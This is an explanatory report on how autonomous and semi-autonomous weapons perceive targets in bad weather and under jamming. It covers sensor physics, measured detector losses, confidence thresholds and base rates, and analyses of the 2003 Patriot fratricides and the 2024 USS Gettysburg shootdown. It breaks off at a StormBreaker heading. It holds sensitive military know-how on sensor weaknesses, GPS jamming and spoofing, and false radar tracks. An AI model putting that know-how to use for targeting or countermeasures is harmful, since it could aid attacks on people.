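# How reliably autonomous weapons perceive targets in bad weather, under jamming and against deception

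## How a weapon senses and recognises a target, and what weather does to it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It finds targets with sensors such as cameras, thermal imagers and radar, and recognises them with software, usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures. Armed forces already use weapons that do some of this, including missile-defence batteries, homing bombs and attack drones that steer themselves at the end of a flight. All of them depend on perception, which turns raw sensor signals into a description such as "tank, 400 metres, moving left". Fog, snow, dust, darkness and radio jamming reduce the information the sensors provide, and an enemy has good reason to hide or deceive. It is hard to establish how often perception fails under these conditions, because armed forces and manufacturers publish few measurements.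 Much of the open evidence comes from research on driverless cars, which use the same kinds of sensors and software.

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds only the US forces. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The group has to be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks. A weapon ordered to search an area and strike any tank of a certain model would therefore count as autonomous. Even in the US, these definitions are disputed. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

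A guided bomb that picks its own aim point usually counts as semi-autonomous, but it is still relevant here. The crew chooses a target, such as a tank, and releases the bomb. Near the end of the fall, the sensor in its nose, called the seeker, switches on, finds something that matches and steers the bomb to it. If a bus has stopped beside the tank by then, or fog hides the tank but not the bus, what the bomb hits depends on its perception, and there may be no time for anyone to check. The directive classes such "lock-on-after-launch" munitions as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen target in view. It expressly covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection, but not those that an operator steers by laser or wire.

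### From signal to decision

A weapon's targeting process has five steps. In the first, the sensor produces a signal by turning arriving light, heat or radio energy into numbers. In detection, software marks the places where something stands out. In a camera image, the mark is usually a rectangular box with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Classification gives the box a label, such as "tank" or "lorry", and many networks detect and classify in one pass. Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next into a path, which gives the object's speed and a predicted position. In the decision step, a person or a programmed rule compares the result with the weapon's instructions and fires, keeps looking or breaks off.

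Each step can use only what the step before it produces. Suppose a detector finds 90 tanks out of 100, the classifier labels nine-tenths of those correctly, and the tracker holds nine-tenths of what remains. The chain delivers about 73 tanks. If fog cuts the detector's 90 to 40, the chain delivers about 32, even though the classifier and tracker work as well as before. A tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames, which helps when misses are random, but in fog they mostly aren't, because a faint target stays faint from frame to frame.

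A detector can locate an object accurately and still mislabel it. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene at night in which Faster R-CNN, a widely used detection network, drew a box almost exactly around a train but labelled it a bus, with a confidence of 0.999. A tracker would have followed the train without difficulty, and a rule requiring high confidence would have accepted the wrong label. When a detector misses a vehicle altogether, as Li and colleagues point out, there is no box and therefore no confidence score to examine.

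### What each sensor measures

Visible-light cameras record reflected light at wavelengths of 400 to 780 nanometres, the range humans can see (Beigi and Park, 2025, *Impact of Critical Situations on Autonomous Vehicles and Strategies for Improvement*). They give fine detail and colour at low cost, but a single camera cannot measure distance directly. Fog and dust reduce contrast, rain and snow streak the image and cover the lens, darkness removes the light the camera needs, and hot ground makes the air above it shimmer. Radio jamming does not affect the camera, though it can cut the link that carries the picture to an operator.

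Thermal imagers measure the infrared radiation that objects give off by their own warmth, so they work in complete darkness, and a running engine stands out against cold soil. They fail when the target and its background are the same temperature, which can happen as the ground warms in the morning and cools in the evening, an effect known as thermal crossover. Hot ground also hides a person or a parked vehicle, and rain reduces contrast by evening out surface temperatures. Beigi and Park's claim that infrared sensors operate effectively in fog, snow and rain is too broad. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites reports that dense fog and light precipitation made both thermal and ordinary cameras much less effective during the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick airport for 36 hours.

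Radar measures distance by timing the echoes of the radio waves it sends out, and speed by the shift in the echoes' frequency. Car radars work near 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Darkness doesn't affect them, and fog and dust have little effect, but heavy rain weakens the signal and returns echoes of its own. Jamming is a greater danger than weather because a radar's signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. The echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance, while a jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square, so a modest transmitter can drown out the echo at long range.

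Lidar works like radar but uses laser pulses instead of radio waves, and it builds a precise three-dimensional map from individual points. Fog and dust weaken the pulse on its way out and back, and they also reflect some of its light to the sensor. The usual processing method keeps only the peaks in the returning light. In dense fog, this method discards most of the returns from real objects, according to an analysis in *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset recorded in artificial fog.

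Satellite navigation gives the weapon its own position but no information about the target. Weather hardly affects it. Ordinary receivers are accurate to between 1 and 10 metres, according to Beigi and Park, and correction signals can bring that down to centimetres. But the signals come from some 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely faint, so a jammer on the ground can easily drown them out, and a transmitter that imitates them can shift the computed position without any warning. In *Analysis of the sensor architecture for a level 3 autonomy system* (2026), Jakubowski and Wiech work out a set of sensors for a Polish self-propelled mortar and treat such interference as common in combat. Without the signals, the vehicle can estimate its position by adding up its own measured movements, but small errors accumulate, especially because tracks slip. A position error can make the navigation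 system point a camera at the wrong patch of ground, so the weapon looks for its target in the wrong place.

The mortar study also lists problems that have little to do with the atmosphere. Mud blocks a camera's view. Cameras and lidars need a steady mount, but at 50 km/h the vehicle's tracks shake it about 50 to 70 times a second. A lidar that scans horizontally registers a ditch as empty space.

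In *Towards Reliable Perception for Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Challenging Conditions*, Peynot, Underwood and Scheding (2009) mounted laser scanners, a 94-gigahertz radar, a colour camera and a thermal camera on one vehicle and exposed them to dust, smoke and artificial rain. In heavy dust the lasers often measured the distance to the cloud instead of to the objects behind it, and software could mistake the cloud for a large obstacle. The strongest radar echo weakened by about 5% in dust, 3.5% in smoke and 2% in heavy rain. Rain disturbed only 0.2% of the laser readings, but in one example the error reached 3 metres. Dust degraded the thermal image less than the colour image, and smoke had no measurable effect on the thermal image. The radar's distances were noisier and less accurate than the laser's in every condition. The test area was roughly ten metres across, whereas a seeker may have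 to look through a kilometre or more. Results like these support sensor fusion, which combines several sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness.

### Why long waves get through and show less

Fog droplets are mostly a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a thousandth of a millimetre, much shorter than the droplets are wide, and they scatter it strongly. Thermal imagers use wavelengths of around a hundredth of a millimetre, about the width of the droplets. Thin fog with small droplets therefore lets through noticeably more heat radiation than visible light, while thick fog with large droplets stops both, which fits the reports from Gatwick. A 4-millimetre radar wave is hundreds of times longer than a typical droplet is wide and passes through fog with little loss. Raindrops are a millimetre or more across, close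 to the radar's wavelength, so a downpour affects this kind of radar more than fog does.

The price is detail. The smallest angle that a lens or antenna can resolve is roughly 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the opening. A small missile might have room for an opening of 10 centimetres. At a distance of one kilometre this gives:

- visible light (0.55 micrometres): about 7 millimetres
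- thermal infrared (10 micrometres): about 12 centimetres
- radar (4 millimetres): about 49 metres

These are physical limits, and the pixels of a real camera usually set a coarser one. The radar in this example can detect a large object a kilometre away and measure how fast it is approaching, but a tank and a bus side by side at that range merge into one echo. Timing the echoes recovers some detail along the line of sight, and the radar that Peynot and colleagues used could distinguish distances 0.2 metres apart. A radar on a moving aircraft can also combine echoes from many points along its path to imitate a much larger antenna. Even so, radar is the sensor that copes best with bad weather but is least able to identify an object, and Beigi and Park judge that automotive radar lacks the resolution for fine-grained classification.

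### How fog removes contrast

For a camera, the loss in fog follows a simple law. If *d* is the distance to the target and *V* the visibility,

remaining contrast = exp(−3.912 *d* / *V*)

Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is defined as the distance at which a black object against the horizon keeps 2% of its contrast, so the decay constant is 3.912 (−ln 0.02) divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 500 metres, a target at 250 metres keeps exp(−1.956), or about 14%, of its contrast.

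An ordinary digital image has 256 grey levels. Suppose a camouflaged vehicle differs from the field behind it by 20% of that scale in clear air, or about 51 levels. In this fog the difference shrinks to 7 levels at 250 metres and to a single level at 500 metres, which the camera's noise will hide. A visibility of 500 metres means that a person could just make out a black object at that distance, not that a camera can find targets that far away. Lidar does worse than a camera at the same distance because its light crosses the fog twice. Only about 2% of the pulse's energy survives the round trip to a target at 250 metres, before any other loss. The law assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks.

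Researchers often give fog density as an extinction coefficient, the rate at which light is lost per metre, which equals 3.912 / *V*, where *V* is the visibility in metres. Converting these coefficients to visibility shows that they use words like "light" and "moderate" inconsistently. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) has four classes from light to very heavy fog, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.12, or visibilities of about 130 down to 33 metres. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), moderate fog means a visibility of 150 metres, which is thinner than the other study's light fog. A statement that a system "works in light fog" therefore means little unless it gives the visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that real-world datasets typically have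 no record of visibility, and this is one reason why so many experiments add computed fog to clear pictures.

Distance also harms recognition by making the target smaller in the image. To detect something, a system needs only a spot that differs from its surroundings. To recognise a tank, it needs the features that separate a tank from a lorry, such as the turret, the gun and the line of the hull, and each of these has to cover its own pixels. The Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb from American experiments with human observers in the 1950s, put detection at about two pixels across the target's smaller dimension and recognition at about eight. Take a vehicle 2.4 metres high and a camera whose pixels each cover 20 centimetres at one kilometre. The vehicle fills two pixels at 6 kilometres and eight at 1.5, so between those distances an observer can detect it without recognising it. Software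 also needs enough pixels, and Levy Birkental and colleagues report that research on drone detection treats 10 pixels as the smallest target size for reliable detection. With lidar, fewer laser points land on a vehicle as it gets further away. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, labels a vehicle only if at least five points land on it. This rule captured 99.9% of vehicles nearer than about 20 metres and 72% of those at roughly 70 to 100 metres. These percentages describe the labels and not any detector's performance, but a detector has to work from the same few points.

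### Misses, false detections and the threshold

A miss is a real target or obstacle that the system fails to report. A false detection is a report of a target or obstacle that is not there or is something else. No one can eliminate both with a given detector, because it produces many faint candidates and someone has to set the confidence threshold at which a candidate counts. The invented figures below show the effect of moving that threshold for a detector run on images containing 100 real tanks.

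| Confidence threshold | Tanks found | Misses | False detections | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 93 | 7 | 240 | 28% |

Recall is the share of real targets found (60%, 80% and 93% here), and precision is the share of reports that are right. A claim that a system "finds 93% of tanks" gives only its recall, so it can be true and still leave out the 240.

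Bad weather worsens the trade-off between missed objects and false detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked for thresholds that would keep an unmodified standard detector's misses below 20% of objects. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weathers. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses just under 20%, but with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. On another set of road images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, and reducing misses to 20% resulted in 43 to 117 false detections per image. The method also requires the system to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not recognise fog.

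The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Taylor and colleagues define λ as the number of false detections a user will accept to avoid one miss. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is real. Measured in false detections, the expected harm is λ*p* from dropping the candidate and 1 − *p* from keeping it, so it is better to keep it when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). A driver who would rather brake nine times for nothing than hit one pedestrian has λ = 9 and should react to anything above 10%. For a weapon, a false detection can be worse than a miss, since it may mean an attack on a bus. If a commander considers one such error as bad as nine missed tanks, λ is 1/9 and the weapon should hold fire below 90%. The threshold for an air-defence battery under missile attack lies somewhere in between, because a miss can also kill people. These differences are a good reason not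 to apply a threshold, or a success rate, from cars directly to weapons.

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, researchers group detections by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If 100 detections have an average confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, the gap is 0.2. A weapon with this gap that held fire below 90% confidence would be firing on candidates that are real only seven times in ten.

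### Measured losses in fog, rain, snow and darkness

A detector learns from examples, and its accuracy holds in conditions that resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as when a detector trained on summer photographs is used in snow. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a shift reduces accuracy. They trained five detectors of different designs on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage, and tested them on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in bad weather and at night. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages precision over all levels of recall and over the four classes (car, bus, truck and person). The table gives the percentage of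 the clear-weather score that the detectors lost, from the least affected to the most.

| Condition | Test images | All classes | Cars | Buses | Buses in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 0–11% | 0% | 23 |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 6–15% | 51–68% | 200 |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 0% | 45–66% | 68 |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 22–34% | 77–88% | 57 |

Darkness lowered the scores most, and they fell much more for the rarer vehicles than for cars, which made up most of the training examples. The clear-weather score comes from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so part of each loss may come from different streets, cameras and buses rather than the weather. The zero loss for buses in fog is based on 23 buses. The detectors found these more easily than the buses on clear days, but the study records any gain as zero. Without a visibility figure, we can't tell how thick the fog was.

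Calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and its correctness, stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three detectors of the YOLO family, a popular group of fast networks. This held even at night, when they lost more than half their accuracy. For Faster R-CNN, the error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for the fifth detector, DETR, it rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. A well-calibrated detector can still miss many targets, because calibration error is measured only on the boxes the detector produces and leaves out the targets it misses.

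Fog did almost no harm in this test, which seems odd given the findings of Levy Birkental and colleagues, who studied cameras that watch the sky for drones. They added simulated fog to real footage at ten densities. On a stricter version of the same measure, a YOLO detector trained on clear footage scored 0.567 without fog, 0.373 at the lightest density, 0.066 at the sixth and 0.022 at the tenth. About a third of the total loss occurred at the lightest density. The remaining boxes were still placed accurately on the drones, but the detector's confidence dropped, and recall fell with it, from 92% to 38% by the third density. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images helped considerably at the middle densities but lowered the clear-weather score by 9%, and this detector still scored only 0.093 at the tenth density.

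The two results can both be right. The street test involved mostly cars, in fog of unknown thickness, while the other involved drones against a plain sky, where there is so little contrast that losing a little removes most of it. The design of the drone experiment also made it severe, because the fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, where the camera operators had kept the drones. That fog does not correspond to any visibility in metres. With evenly spread fog, the same detector still scored 0.114 at the highest density, five times its score with the centred fog. The steep early decline appeared with both kinds of fog. It is the more useful finding, because a trial on one clear day and one very foggy day would show that the system works in the first and fails in the second, but not where in between it stops working.

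Finding that point means testing many conditions, and the result is an operating envelope, the stated conditions within which tests have shown a system to work. Li and colleagues mapped one for each of three detectors. They edited 7,481 road photographs to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground in 4,201 combinations, and checked where each detector reached a score of 0.65 on a measure that penalises both misses and false detections. The best detector in clear weather, where it scored 0.782, passed in 3,007 of the combinations, and the other two passed in 2,266 and 489. But it was not the best in every condition. At the darkest setting, with fog limiting visibility to about 130 metres, it was the only one of the three to fail, narrowly, with 0.643 against 0.663 and 0.667. One detector's envelope was also a poor guide to another's. When Li and colleagues used the boundary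 measured for one detector to predict where another would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, against about 1% with the detector's own boundary. Predictions were also less accurate when the same detector was moved to a new view on a known route. Without any test of the new view, they were right in about 78% of weather conditions.

Even a map of 4,201 combinations covers only what its makers thought to vary. An edge case is a rare situation that design and testing did not cover, such as a tank on a railway wagon or a bus with a tarpaulin over its windows and snow on its roof. Engineers can measure how thick fog is and plan a test for thicker fog, but they have no such scale for edge cases.

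## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen on board. Both times the soldiers thought they were firing at an incoming missile. The sky was crowded with friendly aircraft and radar signals, the batteries had weak communication links to the rest of the force, and the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The published findings do not attribute either shootdown to weather.

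A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Radar shows little of an object's shape, so the software classifies an object mainly by comparing its flight with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

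Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar weapons.

### The Tornado

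The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was 23:48 on 22 March in the time zone the Royal Air Force used and 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources differ on the date. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's own signal. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, heading directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres).

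The rule that misclassified the aircraft had criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew had about one minute to decide. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the destruction of the aircraft at three minutes, which includes the missile's flight. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

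IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off and found it working, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen could follow the procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though its published summary does not explain how they would have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

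The battery could also reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that it fired without human action. The board judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

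According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command, which commanded the war, said that the transponder failure led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft. The British board gave a broader explanation, listing that failure as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. The board's account is more convincing because the transponder failure explains why nothing corrected the classification, but not why the system classified a descending bomber as a missile.

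### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot shot him down near Karbala. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track a missile too. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also classified the aircraft as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position and the unit it was defending. Each report made the other groups more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain why the equipment and three groups of soldiers mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Another report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that the soldiers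 violated standard launch procedures but gives no details.

According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second check before any shot after the loss of the Tornado, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode and the system had a hostile track, the first launcher to become ready fired.

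Central Command's summary suggests that a headquarters decided to shoot. According to Hawley, nobody did, and the launch followed from an order whose effect the director had forgotten or never known. Hawley was writing fourteen years later, but he had studied the incidents for the Army and discussed them with its investigators. In both accounts, people and equipment were treating the airspace around a friendly aircraft as the path of a missile.

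The missile that hit White's F/A-18 was a PAC-3, a Patriot interceptor that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. It flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, but that missile was a false detection. The seeker then made a second error by locking on to the F/A-18, the only real object nearby.

### How overlapping radars and missing links corrupt tracks

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mechanism for the false tracks. In Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, two similar radars in the same operating mode follow one aircraft. If a pulse from the second radar also bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly late, the first radar can record it as an echo of its own pulse from something further away. The false target, or ghost, appears at an extra distance of

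extra distance = *c* Δ*t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* the delay between the two echoes. In Postol's example the delay is 0.1 milliseconds, which puts the ghost 15 kilometres behind the aircraft.

The false distance also changes the apparent height and speed, because the ghost lies in the same direction as the aircraft. If an aircraft is 20 kilometres from the radar and 6 kilometres up, a ghost 35 kilometres away on the same line is 10.5 kilometres up. Speed across the radar's line of sight increases in the same proportion, so an aircraft crossing at 280 metres per second has a ghost crossing at 490. If the aircraft flies level and away from the radar, the ghost also loses height. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as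 the Iraqi Al-Samoud.

Postol calls this a guess in his title, and he based it on geometry and estimated battery positions, not on the recorded radar signals. Later work supports it. Hawley attributes the false track of 2 April to interference, and Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), describes the same effect between Patriot radars that operated close together and tracked the same aircraft. There had also been warnings. CBS-11, a Texas television station, reported on an Army briefing that described false missile tracks at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the invasion.

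If the batteries' own radars caused the interference, the agreement between them on 2 April was weak evidence that the target was a missile. If two observers each make a mistake once in 1,000 cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in a million cases. Radars that interfere with each other, or crews who hear each other's reports, can easily be wrong together. Sensor fusion has the same weakness when one disturbance affects several sensors.

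Communication links should help a battery by letting it compare its track with reports from other sensors. Software must first decide which reports concern the same object, a step called correlation. If correlation fails, one aircraft can appear as two tracks, and the label "friendly" may stay with the wrong one. Ding describes how this may have contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In one reconstruction, the ship's Aegis combat system automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone on the Vincennes who looked up the old number would have received data for that descending aircraft. Several crew members reported that the airliner was descending, although they may instead have mistaken its decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

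### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of its classified report. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending; eight engagements succeeded and one probably did. In discussing the friendly-fire incidents, the board identified three shortcomings. The first was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was that air-defence systems did not share and correlate their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

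Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The board gives the ratio as 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged, though it is closer to 4,600. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriots left another six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land, and including those would lower the ratio to about 2,700. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small chance of error each time could then lead a Patriot to shoot one down.

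The effect of such a ratio is easy to underestimate. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of missiles and calls only 0.1% of friendly tracks hostile. If there are *n* friendly tracks for each missile, then

share of hostile calls that are friends = 0.001*n* / (0.001*n* + 0.99)

| Friendly tracks per missile | Friends called hostile, per missile | Missiles called hostile, per missile | Share of hostile calls that are friends |
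|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.99 | 80% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. With one friend per missile, its hostile calls are almost always right, but with 1,000 friends per missile they are right only about half the time. This is the base-rate problem, in which the reliability of an alarm depends on how common real threats are as well as on the quality of the detector. With 4,000 friends per missile, keeping friends down to 1% of hostile calls would require a classifier that mislabels only one friendly track in 400,000.

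According to Hawley, the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been hardly any friendly aircraft to confuse with them. The Army then used Patriot in the lower and much busier airspace over Iraq.

During the war, Patriots engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of one in 20,500, about a twentieth of the 0.1% in the table. The comparison is loose, because one flight could produce many tracks, some flights never came within range of a Patriot, and the figure counts only errors that ended in a shot. Ding gives a higher share, 25%, by counting three incidents among 12 engagements. The third was on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked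 on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar in response, without casualties. Because the aircraft fired at the battery, this incident is weak evidence of how often Patriots shot at friendly aircraft.

IFF matters so much because a friendly aircraft must both move like a missile and fail to answer before the system classifies it as one. If 2% of friendly aircraft fit the movement criteria and one in 20 fails to answer, only 0.1% will meet both conditions, as in the table, provided the failures are unrelated. For an aircraft whose transponder has failed, the risk goes back up to 2% without any change in the classifier, and neither its crew nor the crew on the ground may know about the failure.

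A battery can be right to fire even when a hostile classification is probably wrong. By the rule in the previous section, a 20% chance that the target is a real missile justifies firing if failing to stop a missile is at least four times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft. Patriot crews had reason to fear letting a missile through. In 1991 a timing error in the software left a battery unable to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. Ding notes that specialists already knew of the error and had written a correction. But a commander needs an estimate of the chance that the target is real to apply the rule, and a symbol that reads "anti-radiation missile" doesn't include one.

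### The classifier, the crew and the Army that trained them

One explanation is that the equipment was at fault. Its criteria for classifying missiles were too broad, interference produced false tracks, and IFF often failed. Ding traces these faults to the way the US military buys software. Engineers settled the requirements early, and the soldiers who would use the system tested it only near the end, when changing the basic design was expensive. Operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training.

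Hawley gives more weight to the people and the organisation. Hawley thinks success in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army complacent. It then used less experienced crews, shortened their training and drilled them in fixed procedures, though Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that operators would trust automation too much and lose track of what it was doing. The general who asked for the later study complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley responds that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. An automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

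The two explanations overlap and don't rest on independent evidence. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's research, and Hawley also calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and criticises the same procurement approach. The explanations differ most on how much a better crew could have helped. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information, whereas the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

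The Tornado shootdown supports both the design and the training explanations. Tighter classification criteria would probably have kept the missile symbol off the screen, and a more alert crew could not have repaired the aircraft's transponder. But the software would probably have corrected itself if the crew had held fire, and the Army had trained them to fire. Holding fire is dangerous against a real anti-radiation missile, so the crew would also have needed to know how unlikely one was. Training explains more of the last step in the F/A-18 shootdown. A director who understood the automatic mode would not have ordered the launchers to ready with a doubtful track on the system. Better training would not have removed the false track, though, and a design in which readying the launchers could not trigger a launch would have prevented the shootdown even if the director was confused.

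After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes but left crews too little time to stop many ballistic missiles. The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was too short, and that errors like those of 2003 recurred in operational tests of new software when events departed from the script.

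### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives misidentification as the official cause, and lists poor integrated training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup" among the contributing factors.

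Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and USS Gettysburg had identified the first jet as one of the missiles. The full investigation also describes failing equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on repeated IFF faults, including out-of-date displays and replies that the system did not match to other tracking data. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

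Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. As with the Tornado, people took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence that the aircraft were not friendly, when the equipment was at fault.

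Here the captain decided to fire. The investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available, but also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team could not help. A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person relies on the same wrong label that the machine uses. The strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us." A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis.

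## StormBreaker: a bomb built to find moving targets through cloud and rain

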